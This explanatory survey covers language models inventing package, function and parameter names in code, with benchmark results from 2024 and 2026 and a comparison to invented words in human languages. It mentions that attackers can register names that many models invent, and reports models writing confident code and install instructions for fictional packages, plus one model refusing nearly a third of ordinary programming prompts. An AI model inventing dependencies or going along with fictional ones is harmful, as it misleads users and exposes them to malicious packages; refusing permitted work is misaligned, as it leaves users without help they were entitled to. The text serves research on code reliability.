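# Invented names in AI-written code, and whether language models also invent words and grammar in human languages

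## What "nonexistent" means in code and in a human language

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. People use language models to answer questions, translate and write software. Nearly all software uses packages, which are named bundles of reusable code. A programmer installs packages and calls the functions inside them by name. Language models sometimes write the name of a package that is on no public list, or of a function that a real package doesn't contain. Such code usually reads well, but it fails when someone runs it.

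Researchers call this hallucination, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as generating factually incorrect text, especially by inventing people or facts that don't exist. The term also implies that the invention is plausible. Unlike a string of random letters, an invented name can fool a reader because it can look just like the real names around it.

People who read machine-written Irish, Norwegian or Greenlandic have reported words that no speaker knows and sometimes wrong grammar, which sounds like the same problem as invented names in code. "Does not exist" is much simpler to say of a Python function than of a word, and any comparison has to start with that difference, even though it is natural to suppose that both problems have the same cause.

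### How a model writes a string it never saw

A model predicts the next word as a set of probabilities. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in a worked example by Jurafsky and Martin gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks a word at random in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. It then adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the text is complete. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a list.

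Models predict tokens, and a token can be a word, part of a word or a single byte. Most common English words are single tokens. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, the sample vocabulary has a single entry for "undoubtedly", while "bestest" and "beeaaaach" are split into smaller known pieces. In the extreme case, the pieces are single characters or bytes, and a model with such a vocabulary can write any string.

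*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) searched the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, for words absent from the 7.7 billion words of its training text. About 2 in every 1,000 words were new, the same rate as in human text from the same source. Of these new words, 96% of GPT-2's were well formed, compared with 99% of the human ones. GPT-2's well-formed words included "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". Its malformed ones included "watchmakers's" and "752th", which has the regular ending -th instead of the exceptional -nd.

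GPT-2 seems to form such words in two ways. In one case, the text so far contained "LHAW", a string that never occurs in the training text, and GPT-2 then wrote "LHAWs", apparently by following the rule of adding -s to a stem. In another, the prompt contained "torero", a Spanish word for a bullfighter, and GPT-2 produced "tearingros" and "tearsros". No rule of English adds -ro to a verb. McCoy and colleagues attribute these words to analogy, with other forms of "tear" replacing the "tore" in "torero".

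Language models have become better at forming new words since GPT-2. In *KoAGE* (2026), a set of tests on new Korean words, GPT-3.5 Turbo formed new words in 0% of sessions under the full test procedure, while the proprietary models of 2025 and 2026 did so in 65–100%. Making up strings is therefore normal for a language model, and whether a new string is an error depends on something outside the model.

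### The layers of code

Code can go wrong at several levels, and Python, the language used in most of the research, has a different error for each. The examples here use pandas, a Python library for tables of data, in which `df` is the usual name for a table.

| Layer | Example of a failure | Python's error |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a function call without its closing bracket | SyntaxError |
| Package | importing a package that isn't there | ModuleNotFoundError |
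| Function | `df.write_csv("out.csv")` | AttributeError |
| Parameter | `df.to_csv("out.csv", separator=";")`, where pandas has `sep` | TypeError |

A library's API consists of the functions and parameters it offers. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, group wrong packages, functions and parameters as "imaginary features" and describe the result as code that would work if the imagined thing existed. They also include some mismatched data types.

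In code, it is easy to check whether a name exists, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Python packages are listed in a public registry, PyPI, and JavaScript packages in another, npm. When Python code uses a function or parameter, the interpreter (the program that runs the code) either finds the name in the installed library or stops with an error. The answer does depend on when and where one checks. For example, Polars, a rival to pandas, used to have a method called `groupby`, which is now `group_by`. A real package that isn't installed also raises the same error as an invented one, and the category that Miranda-Pena and colleagues use for missing modules includes both, since it covers anything absent "in the environment and/or in real life".

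Syntax errors are mostly rare. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested 105,958 code samples from 16 models and found an average syntax error rate of 0.0020; seven of the models made no such errors. It builds on that observation by defining a code hallucination as code that is syntactically correct and perhaps plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. This broad definition covers faulty logic and exhausted memory as well as wrong names. Miranda-Pena and colleagues did find syntax errors in as many as 15.6% of cases from one of the larger models they tested, but mainly because models mixed explanations in ordinary language into the code.

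### The layers of a language

A human language has levels too. Grammar in the narrow sense governs how words fit together, and "the rivers was deep" breaks its rules. Morphology, or word formation, governs how stems, endings and sound changes make up a single word, and "752th" breaks its rules. Vocabulary is the set of words that people use. A form can follow all the rules of word formation and still be missing from the vocabulary.

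Technical terms need separate treatment because each one names a particular thing. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that don't exist, contains deliberately invented terms. Some were made by splicing words together, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". Others were made by replacing half the words in a real multiword term, sometimes with other real words. A fake term can therefore consist entirely of dictionary words, in which case looking up each word separately would not show that the term is fake.

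Human languages have no registry. Dictionaries come closest, but they lag behind usage. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of new Chinese expressions, defines new words as ones that emerge from everyday communication. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doomscrolling", which people coined because they had a use for it. It was a word before any dictionary listed it. Speakers are therefore the final judges, and they can disagree with each other or change their minds. A workable test is to call a word invented if no dictionary lists it and no speaker recognises it. This still leaves doubtful cases, since a specialist may know a term that other speakers don't.

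### `write_csv` and "goed"

A pandas user reads a CSV file, which is a table in plain text, with `read_csv` and writes one with `DataFrame.to_csv`. There is no `write_csv` in pandas' *Input/output* reference, although it would be the obvious counterpart to `read_csv`. Polars, a library that does a similar job, does have `DataFrame.write_csv`. According to *PandasBench* (2025), Polars implements almost none of the pandas API, so a name that is right in one library may well be wrong in the other.

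Suppose a model is writing a pandas script, has written `df.`, and must now save the table. Each probability below is the chance of the first token multiplied by the chance that `_csv` follows it. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Name | Plain pandas script | Pandas script with Polars code higher up |
|---|---|---|
| `to` + `_csv` (exists) | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.380 |
| `write` + `_csv` (doesn't) | 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054 | 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 |

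In the plain script, sampling produces the wrong name about once in 19 tries, and always taking the most probable token would never produce it. In the mixed script, the Polars lines make `write_csv` the most likely name, so always taking the most probable token produces it every time. Reducing the randomness therefore doesn't prevent all such errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite a finding by the security researcher Joseph Spracklen and others that models still invent package names without any random sampling.

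Models write token by token, so they can start a name that has no real completion. Once a model has written `df.write`, no continuation gives a real pandas method. Spracklen described the same problem with package names in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, saying that models "pin themselves in a corner" because the list of packages is finite and the tokens already chosen can rule out every entry.

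The names within pandas are also irregular. `read_json` is paired with `to_json` and `read_stata` with `to_stata`, but `read_sas` and `read_spss` have no counterpart for writing, and `to_latex` has none for reading. Someone who had learned the pandas pattern and never heard of Polars would still wrongly guess that `to_sas` exists.

Confusion between the two libraries is well documented, mostly in the other direction, with pandas habits appearing in Polars code. The Polars developers warn in their user guide that models sometimes return pandas code or invalid Polars code, and often use `groupby` in response to a simple request. This confusion has become much less of a problem. In *Fluent, not native*, on the Polars blog, Nieuwdorp (2026) recalls that a year earlier models frequently mixed the two APIs and produced code that did not run. When Nieuwdorp tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, it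 translated 33 pieces of pandas code into Polars, and 31 ran correctly. The two failures were caused by a missing import and a wrong column reference, not invented functions. The model had only one attempt at each translation, and Polars is well documented, so results could be a good deal worse for an obscure library.

Children make an error similar to `write_csv`. A child learning English typically says "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, then "went" again, a pattern that *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) calls U-shaped learning. The child has learned the rule that adds -ed and applies it to a verb that doesn't take it. Children rarely make the opposite error of treating a regular verb as irregular, such as turning "ping" into "pang", according to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021)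 puts the rate of errors like "goed" below 10% even at the worst point of the curve.

The same work describes how the child recovers. When an adult says "went", the child may silently produce "goed" and notice the mismatch. After enough mismatches, the child learns that "goed" never occurs. Training should act on `write_csv` in a similar way, since each `to_csv` in the pandas code a model learns from makes `write_csv` less likely in that position. When there are few examples, training does less to suppress the general pattern.

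In both English and code, however, a wrong form may already exist elsewhere. When McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for wrong regular forms such as "becomed" and "teached", they found one for each of the 92 basic irregular verbs of English, so a model that writes "goed" may be repeating something it read. Similarly, `write_csv` is a real name in another library, so "nonexistent" here can only mean that it doesn't exist in pandas.

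### Which layer matches an invented function?

Miranda-Pena and colleagues explicitly compare code with language. They start from the 2024 version of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, which defines a hallucination as a response "not faithful to the facts of the world". For code, they take these facts to be existing libraries, existing APIs and any context the user has supplied, so a call to a function that doesn't exist is a kind of false statement. They liken a syntax error to a grammatical error because it violates the internal constraints of the language, so they don't count it as a hallucination.

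This division works well for code. Python can reject a missing bracket without knowing anything about pandas, and it accepts `df.write_csv("out.csv")` as valid syntax even though pandas has no such method. In a human language, the same division puts grammar on one side and facts on the other, and it's not obvious where words belong. A word that no speaker knows isn't false in the way a wrong date is, and it may not break a rule either, as "entermolecule" doesn't. "752th" does break a rule, but only because English has a handful of exceptions to the ending -th. A learner has to know those exceptions one by one, much as a programmer has to know which functions pandas has.

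An invented function seems closest to an invented technical term, which can be well formed and sound right but name nothing. If so, a model could keep inventing terms even in a language whose grammar it has mastered. Another possible match is an invented word form, at least in languages that build long words out of many parts. A model might make fewer of these errors simply by learning the rules of word formation, but learning rules would not help it discover that pandas has no `to_sas` function.

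Neither match is exact, because a new word can work immediately, while a new function name cannot. Readers understand "IKEA-ness" the first time they see it, and nobody has to approve it first. Calling `df.write_csv` in pandas will fail until somebody writes the function.

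## Invented package names, measured in 2024 and again in 2026

Package names are the easiest inventions to count, because a public registry lists every package that exists. A researcher can give a model thousands of programming tasks and look up every package name in its answers. Two large studies did this with the same tasks, one on models from 2023 and 2024 and the other on models in use in April 2026. They collected the names in different ways, so their results are only loosely comparable. In both studies, roughly one in twenty of the names the best models gave was invented, which is only weak evidence that the best models barely improved.

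### The baseline: 576,000 code samples

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were the only commercial models, so the study's "commercial" figure covers a single company. The other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award, and later studies use it as their baseline.

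Half of the tasks were real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers chose 240 subject tags and took the 20 most upvoted questions under each from 2023, and another 20 from all earlier years. For the other half, they had another model, Llama 2 70B, turn the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a request for code. Each model wrote 19,200 code samples per language. Two of the models were made for Python only, so the study tested 30 combinations of model and language and collected 576,000 samples in all.

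Finding the package names in a piece of code is harder than it sounds. The Python line `import cv2` loads a module, which is a unit of code inside a package, and the package that contains this one is `opencv-python`. Nothing in the line connects the two names. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import lines and collected names in three other ways:

- They read install commands (`pip install` or `npm install`), which turned up in about 7% of the output.
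- They gave the model its own code and asked which packages it needed.
- They gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would be useful for it.

They then compared every name with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from January 10, 2024, and counted a name as invented if it wasn't on the list.

The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases, or 19.7%, the package didn't exist, and these cases included 205,474 distinct names. On average, the OpenAI models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and the open models invented 21.7%. The table gives this percentage for six of the models.

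| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 | 4.05 | 5.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76 | 8.65 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.63 | 27.45 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 14.31 | 14.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.12 | 35.71 |

These rates depend heavily on the method. In a 2023 blog post, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, four to six times as high as the Python figures here.

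Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, because someone may already have registered some of the invented names, which would then have looked real. However, part of their design probably pushed the rates up. When they asked which packages would be useful for a task, they told the model to begin its answer with a package name. Some Stack Overflow questions need no package, and some need no code at all, but a model that follows the instruction has to name something. It may then name `os` or `math`, which aren't on PyPI because they are part of Python's standard library.

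In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies wrongly counted such modules as invented. In their own tests of eight small open models, this mistake would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. They didn't recalculate the 2024 figures, so it's unclear how much of the 21.7% comes from miscounting.

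### Repetition, randomness and likeness

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name in one of four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B) and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In the remaining 18%, it came back in some of the runs.

Some of this perfect repetition may come from the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In the main tests, the questions about packages ran at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the repeat runs used the same setting, many of the names would have come back almost automatically. Even so, the repetition means that the invented name was the model's most likely answer, like `write_csv` in the earlier pandas script with Polars code.

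Models invented more package names at higher temperatures, which make their output more random. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, then sharply up to the maximum of 2, where GPT-4 reached 8.9% and GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. The open models accept temperatures up to 5, and at the top of their range they gave more invented names than real ones. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default, so lowering the temperature would help little, at least for the OpenAI models. The researchers also tried preventing the models from choosing unlikely tokens, which slightly raised the rate.

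In Python, all 16 models did worse on topics that had become popular in 2023 than on older ones, by about 10% on average. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the models' training data, which doesn't cover anything after its cutoff date.

The researchers counted how many single-character changes separate each of the 76,489 invented Python names from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, as `request` is from the real package `requests`. Another 37.9% were three to five away, and 48.6% were six or more away, so most of the names were not misspellings of real ones.

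Confusion with other programming languages explains a small part of the total. It is the same kind of mix-up as using a Polars method in a pandas script. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages on npm, and the registries of eight other languages together accounted for 0.8%. But npm had about 5 million packages at the time, so some of these matches may be coincidence. The researchers had also expected to find many packages that were no longer on PyPI, but they found only 133, or 0.17%.

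The models were fairly good at spotting invented names when asked. The researchers took real and invented names from the models' output and asked, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. CodeLlama called almost everything valid. The models that gave the most distinct package names also tended to invent names at the highest rates, which fits the idea that a model is more likely to invent names when it goes beyond the well-known packages.

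### The same tasks in April 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov says they were released between October 2025 and March 2026, although Gemini 2.5 Pro first came out earlier in 2025. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 answers.

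Invented names accounted for between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names a model gave. They often appear right next to real ones. In one JavaScript answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` and, on the next line, the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026. The first three versions gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, because they counted a good deal of correct code as invented. Unlike Spracklen and colleagues, Churilov reads package names from import lines as well as install commands. The line `import cv2` is correct, but a program that looks for a package named `cv2` finds nothing, and the early versions counted many such names as inventions. They also relied on fixed lists of packages from 2025, so any package registered between the date of the list and the test looked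 invented.

In version 4, Churilov stopped counting names that appeared only in import lines if a published table of import names linked them to real packages. Names the model had also written in an install command stayed in the count, since `pip install cv2` would fetch whatever anyone had registered as `cv2`. Churilov then looked up the remaining names in the live registries on November 7 and 8, 2026, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if every check failed to find it. If a package did exist, its creation date showed whether it was there when the model wrote the name.

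These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model answered, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

Extraction errors can be much larger than this. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented Python packages and tested it on code from Llama 3.1 8B. After a retry, their first version still flagged at least one name as invented in 79% of runs. It was wrongly extracting words such as "github" and "python" from ordinary English sentences. After they fixed this and added a table of import names, the figure was 28.7%, on a larger set of prompts.

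A lookup can also make the opposite error and count a wrong name as correct because a package with that name exists. Half of the 179 names that Raj and Sahu's final detector flagged did exist on PyPI, but the packages looked dubious. For example, programmers import one image-processing library as `skimage`, but its package name is `scikit-image`. The detector flagged `skimage`, which is registered on PyPI as a different package.

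### Counting names or counting answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers that name 40 packages in total, and two of the names are invented, both in the same answer. The mention-level rate is the share of names that are invented, here 2 in 40, or 5%. The generation-level rate is the share of answers with at least one invented name, here 1 in 10, or 10%. Spracklen and colleagues reported only mention-level rates, while Churilov reports both.

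The choice matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 31.51% of the prompts, meaning it declined or returned no usable code. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the mention-level rate. It lowers the generation-level rate because it counts as an answer without an invented name. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the generation-level rate by the share of prompts the model did not refuse. All figures are percentages.

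| Model | Refusals | Invented, of all names | Answers with an invented name | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 4.77 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51 | 5.02 | 2.15 | 3.1 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invention per package name and the lowest per answer. When refusals are excluded, it ranks in the middle. Some of its refusals may have been reasonable, since some of the Stack Overflow questions need no code, but declining nearly a third of programming questions doesn't make a model a usefully safer source of package names.

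The number of packages named per answer also affects the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named about one package for each prompt it didn't refuse, and DeepSeek V3.2 named about two for every three such prompts. Sonnet therefore had more chances to invent a name in each answer. This is why a smaller share of its package names were invented than of DeepSeek's, but a larger share of its answers contained an invented name once refusals are excluded.

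Someone who wants to know whether an answer is safe to run needs the generation-level rate, preferably with refusals excluded. The mention-level rate is better for comparing how reliably models name packages, but it gives more weight to answers with long lists. For example, Djire and colleagues found that 63.1% of all the Rust packages named by the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B were invented, but the average of the per-prompt rates was 39.8%, because longer lists had a higher share of invented names.

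### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, comparing them with GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59% and the OpenAI average of 5.2%. But the 3.59% rate was for Python alone, and the comparison has a different result when the averages are split by language.

| Average share of names that were invented (%) | Python | JavaScript |
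|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's three models, 2024 study | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Open models, 2024 study | 18.5 | 25.6 |
| Five models, 2026 study | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The newer models invent package names slightly more often in Python than OpenAI's models did in 2024, but less than half as often in JavaScript. JavaScript used to have the higher rate, but now Python does for all five models, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are the cause. Python names may contain underscores, dots or hyphens, and a package's name often differs from its module's, so there are more ways to form a plausible wrong name.

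That may be right, but the change in method could also explain part of the reversal. Churilov's table of import names covers only about 1,157 common names, so a correct import of a rarer package can count as an invention. This error affects only Python.

The method also affected how many names the models gave. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo gave about four package names per Python prompt because the researchers asked it directly for lists. Churilov's models gave fewer than one per prompt. Import lines and install commands show which packages a model uses in its code, while a model asked for a list probably names more obscure ones.

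Another reversal supports the same conclusion. In 29 of the 30 tests in 2024, the Stack Overflow questions produced more invented names than the requests written by Llama 2. In 2026 they produced fewer for all five models. Churilov attributes this to machine-written requests being less like the text that models train on, but then the 2024 models should have invented more names for those requests too. A simpler explanation is that Spracklen and colleagues required package names even for questions that didn't need any, and Churilov did not.

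The safest finding is that the best open models have caught up with commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 4.80%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, whereas no open model in the 2024 study got below 13%. But DeepSeek V3.2 is also far larger, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models in the 2024 study with a single size in their names had 34 billion at most.

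Small open models still invent names at rates like those of 2024. Djire and colleagues tested eight such models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even with standard-library modules counted as real, their overall rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Ghostbusters* that rates of invented package names in the latest models have not improved since the original study. They cite recent research that also found a large set of names common to every model. That research sounds like an early version of Churilov's paper, so this is probably not a separate measurement.

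In Churilov's data, tasks about topics from 2023 still produced more invented names than the older tasks, for all five models and both kinds of prompt. On the Stack Overflow questions, for example, the rates were 3.10% for the 2023 topics and 2.28% for the older ones. The end date of the training data can't fully explain this difference, because by 2026 these topics were three years old and the models had almost certainly trained on text about them. Perhaps people have written less about these packages than about popular older ones.

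### Names that every model invents

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family mostly invented different names. Churilov also found only modest overlap, with an average pair of models sharing about 22% of the names that either one invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped the most, sharing 344 of 1,005 names.

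All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but the models wrote them 2,699 times, which is 42% of all their mentions of invented names. The typical invented name is therefore rare and specific to one model, while a small number recur often across all five. That recurrence makes them attractive to attackers, who can register such a name and wait for people to install it.

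Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same name. One is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or by its module's name, and all the companies train on much the same public text. The other is that models extend a real naming pattern too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look exactly like npm package names. These modules come only inside Ember's main package and can't be installed separately, but all five models treated four such names as packages.

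Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package. Names that all the models invented are a special group, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2024 finding that near misses are uncommon. Distance is also a weak measure in registries this large. PyPI now has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, and 81 of the 104 names are within two character changes of a real package.

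### Search tools, newer models and other tests

Churilov tested models without a search tool or access to a package registry. Many programmers now use coding agents, which can search the web and run commands. *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, by the security company TrendAI, compared the two on 100 tasks and found that advanced agents with web search invented about half as many names as models alone. Most tasks produced no invented names in either case. The invented names came from complex requests that called for several new libraries at once, where a model alone invented two to four names and an agent one or two.

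The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the 2026 models' training data, which would make Churilov's rates too low. They also don't cover libraries that appeared after 2023. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek may have switched to a newer model during the test. The rates may not apply to the stronger models released since April 2026.

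*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives a much higher figure for Rust, a language used for operating systems and browsers. The study tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that 22.23% of the packages in their code did not exist. This figure is hard to trust because some of the names counted may not be errors. The researchers say that nearly half are real modules that the model had treated as packages, and that the most common is `thread`, from Rust's standard library. But their program treats whatever comes before a double colon as a possible package name, so it could wrongly count correct code that loads the standard `thread` module and then uses `thread::spawn`.

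Five of the ten most common "invented" names are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Without the first letter, these are ordinary Rust names. The extra "t" looks like the remains of a tab character, which programmers write as `\t`. Zheng and colleagues also found that model size and temperature made little difference to the rate of invented names, unlike in the Python results. This would be expected if many of the errors came from the extraction program.

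Most of these tests let the model choose the packages. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) instead named a nonexistent package in the request and checked whether the model would still write code for it. The 17 open models did so in 94% of cases for npm, 87% for Rust and 63% for PyPI. The rates for the five largest models were only slightly lower, at 87%, 84% and 50%. The npm and Rust figures come from just 22 prompts, so those percentages are rough.

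DeepSeek V3.2 went along with all 22 of these requests. When asked about a fictional npm package for loading settings from a file, it supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. In Churilov's study, the same model invented fewer than 5% of the names it gave. When the user supplies the invented name, the model only has to accept it. The models handled obvious mistakes better, and requests with a misspelled real name misled them only 14% of the time.

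This contrasts with the 2024 test in which three of the four models could usually distinguish real package names from invented ones. The researchers in that test asked whether a package was valid. Dasu and colleagues instead asked for code that used the package, and most of the models wrote nothing about whether it was valid. Wording also had an effect. Across all the impossible requests in their test, which also included fictional algorithms and contradictory requirements, models wrote baseless code 64% of the time when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language.

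## Invented functions and parameters inside real libraries

A model can name a real package and then call a function that the package doesn't contain, like `write_csv` in pandas. These errors are harder to count than invented packages, because each library has its own functions, and they change from one version to the next. Researchers also have to distinguish invented functions from real ones that do the wrong job, and not every study does.

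### How often current models do it

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) lists the functions in 29 versions of three Python libraries for scientific computing: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It tested 13 models without tools or step-by-step reasoning, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026. In one task, a model is given real code with one call missing, a description of the missing function and the library version, and has to write the call.

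The table gives the percentage of answers that named a function found in none of the versions. It covers only functions that changed, appeared or disappeared between versions, which are harder for models than stable ones.

| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.3 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
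| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Progress has been large but uneven. In another task, models had to name a function from its module and a description, with no code around it. For PyTorch, GPT-5.1 invented a name in 34.2% of cases, compared with 5.0% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in that task, but it invented more functions in the code task for all three libraries.

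Cipollone and colleagues conclude that in most errors, the model picks a real function that is wrong for the job rather than inventing one. In the code task, this holds for every model in the table on NumPy and SciPy. On PyTorch, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 invented functions more often than they picked wrong real ones.

A programmer will notice an invented function when the program stops with an error, but code that calls the wrong real function may run and give a wrong result. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a study of problems that developers found in AI-written code, lists 36 cases of calling the wrong real function and 32 of using wrong parameters. In one case, a developer first thought the model had passed the wrong type of data to `selectRelevantChunks`, but it should have called `selectChunks` instead.

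Models also invent parameters, especially when they have to list all of a function's parameters. When Cipollone and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for such lists, 6.5% of the parameters it gave for PyTorch and 16.2% of those for SciPy had never existed. These figures may be somewhat too high, since some functions accept parameters that their listings don't show. When GPT-5.5 only had to write a call, the rates were 2.5% for PyTorch and 2.4% for SciPy. A call usually needs just a few of a function's parameters, so a model can leave out those it is less likely to get right.

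### Rare functions

The clearest evidence on causes comes from CloudAPIBench, an older benchmark introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues built it from the Python libraries for two cloud services, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. They counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code for training models, and called a function rare if it occurred at most 10 times and common if it occurred more than 100 times.

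Each of the 622 tasks has a few lines of code and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the function call. To check an answer, the researchers made a dummy function with the same name and parameters as the real one, and counted the answer as valid if the dummy function accepted the call. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Common (over 100) | Medium (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
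|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 79.51 | 26.67 | 4.49 |

The small CodeGemma was only 14 points behind GPT-4o on common functions, but GPT-4o was right more than eight times as often on rare ones. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn a function, but even GPT-4o failed on most functions it had probably seen ten times or fewer.

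GPT-4o invented a function in about a third of the tasks that needed rare functions. Those calls made up just over half of its failures on these tasks. A third of the failures were calls to the right function with wrong parameters, and the rest were calls to a different real function.

In one task, the comment was "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", and the larger version of CodeGemma wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model apparently built the name from the comment, following the usual naming pattern. Models can invent parameters in the same way, even for a common function. One call to `complete_lifecycle_action` correctly included `LifecycleHookName` but then added `LifecycleHookToken` instead of the real parameter, `LifecycleActionToken`.

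Frequency may not be the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues balanced the groups by the number of parameters a function requires, but rare functions may also be newer or have stranger names. Amazon had only recently released one of the rare functions they give as an example.

### Why documentation can make things worse

An obvious remedy is to give the model the documentation. Jain and colleagues had the model write a first attempt, then used the function name in it to search the documentation. They put the result at the top of the prompt and had the model try again. They set the search to return the right entry only half the time. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for GPT-4o.

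| Documentation | Common | Medium | Rare | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Only when the first attempt looks doubtful | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

GPT-4o nearly always got common functions right on its first attempt, so the documentation could help little, and half the time it described a different function and misled the model. GPT-4o usually got rare functions wrong on its first attempt, so the wrong documentation did less harm and the right documentation helped.

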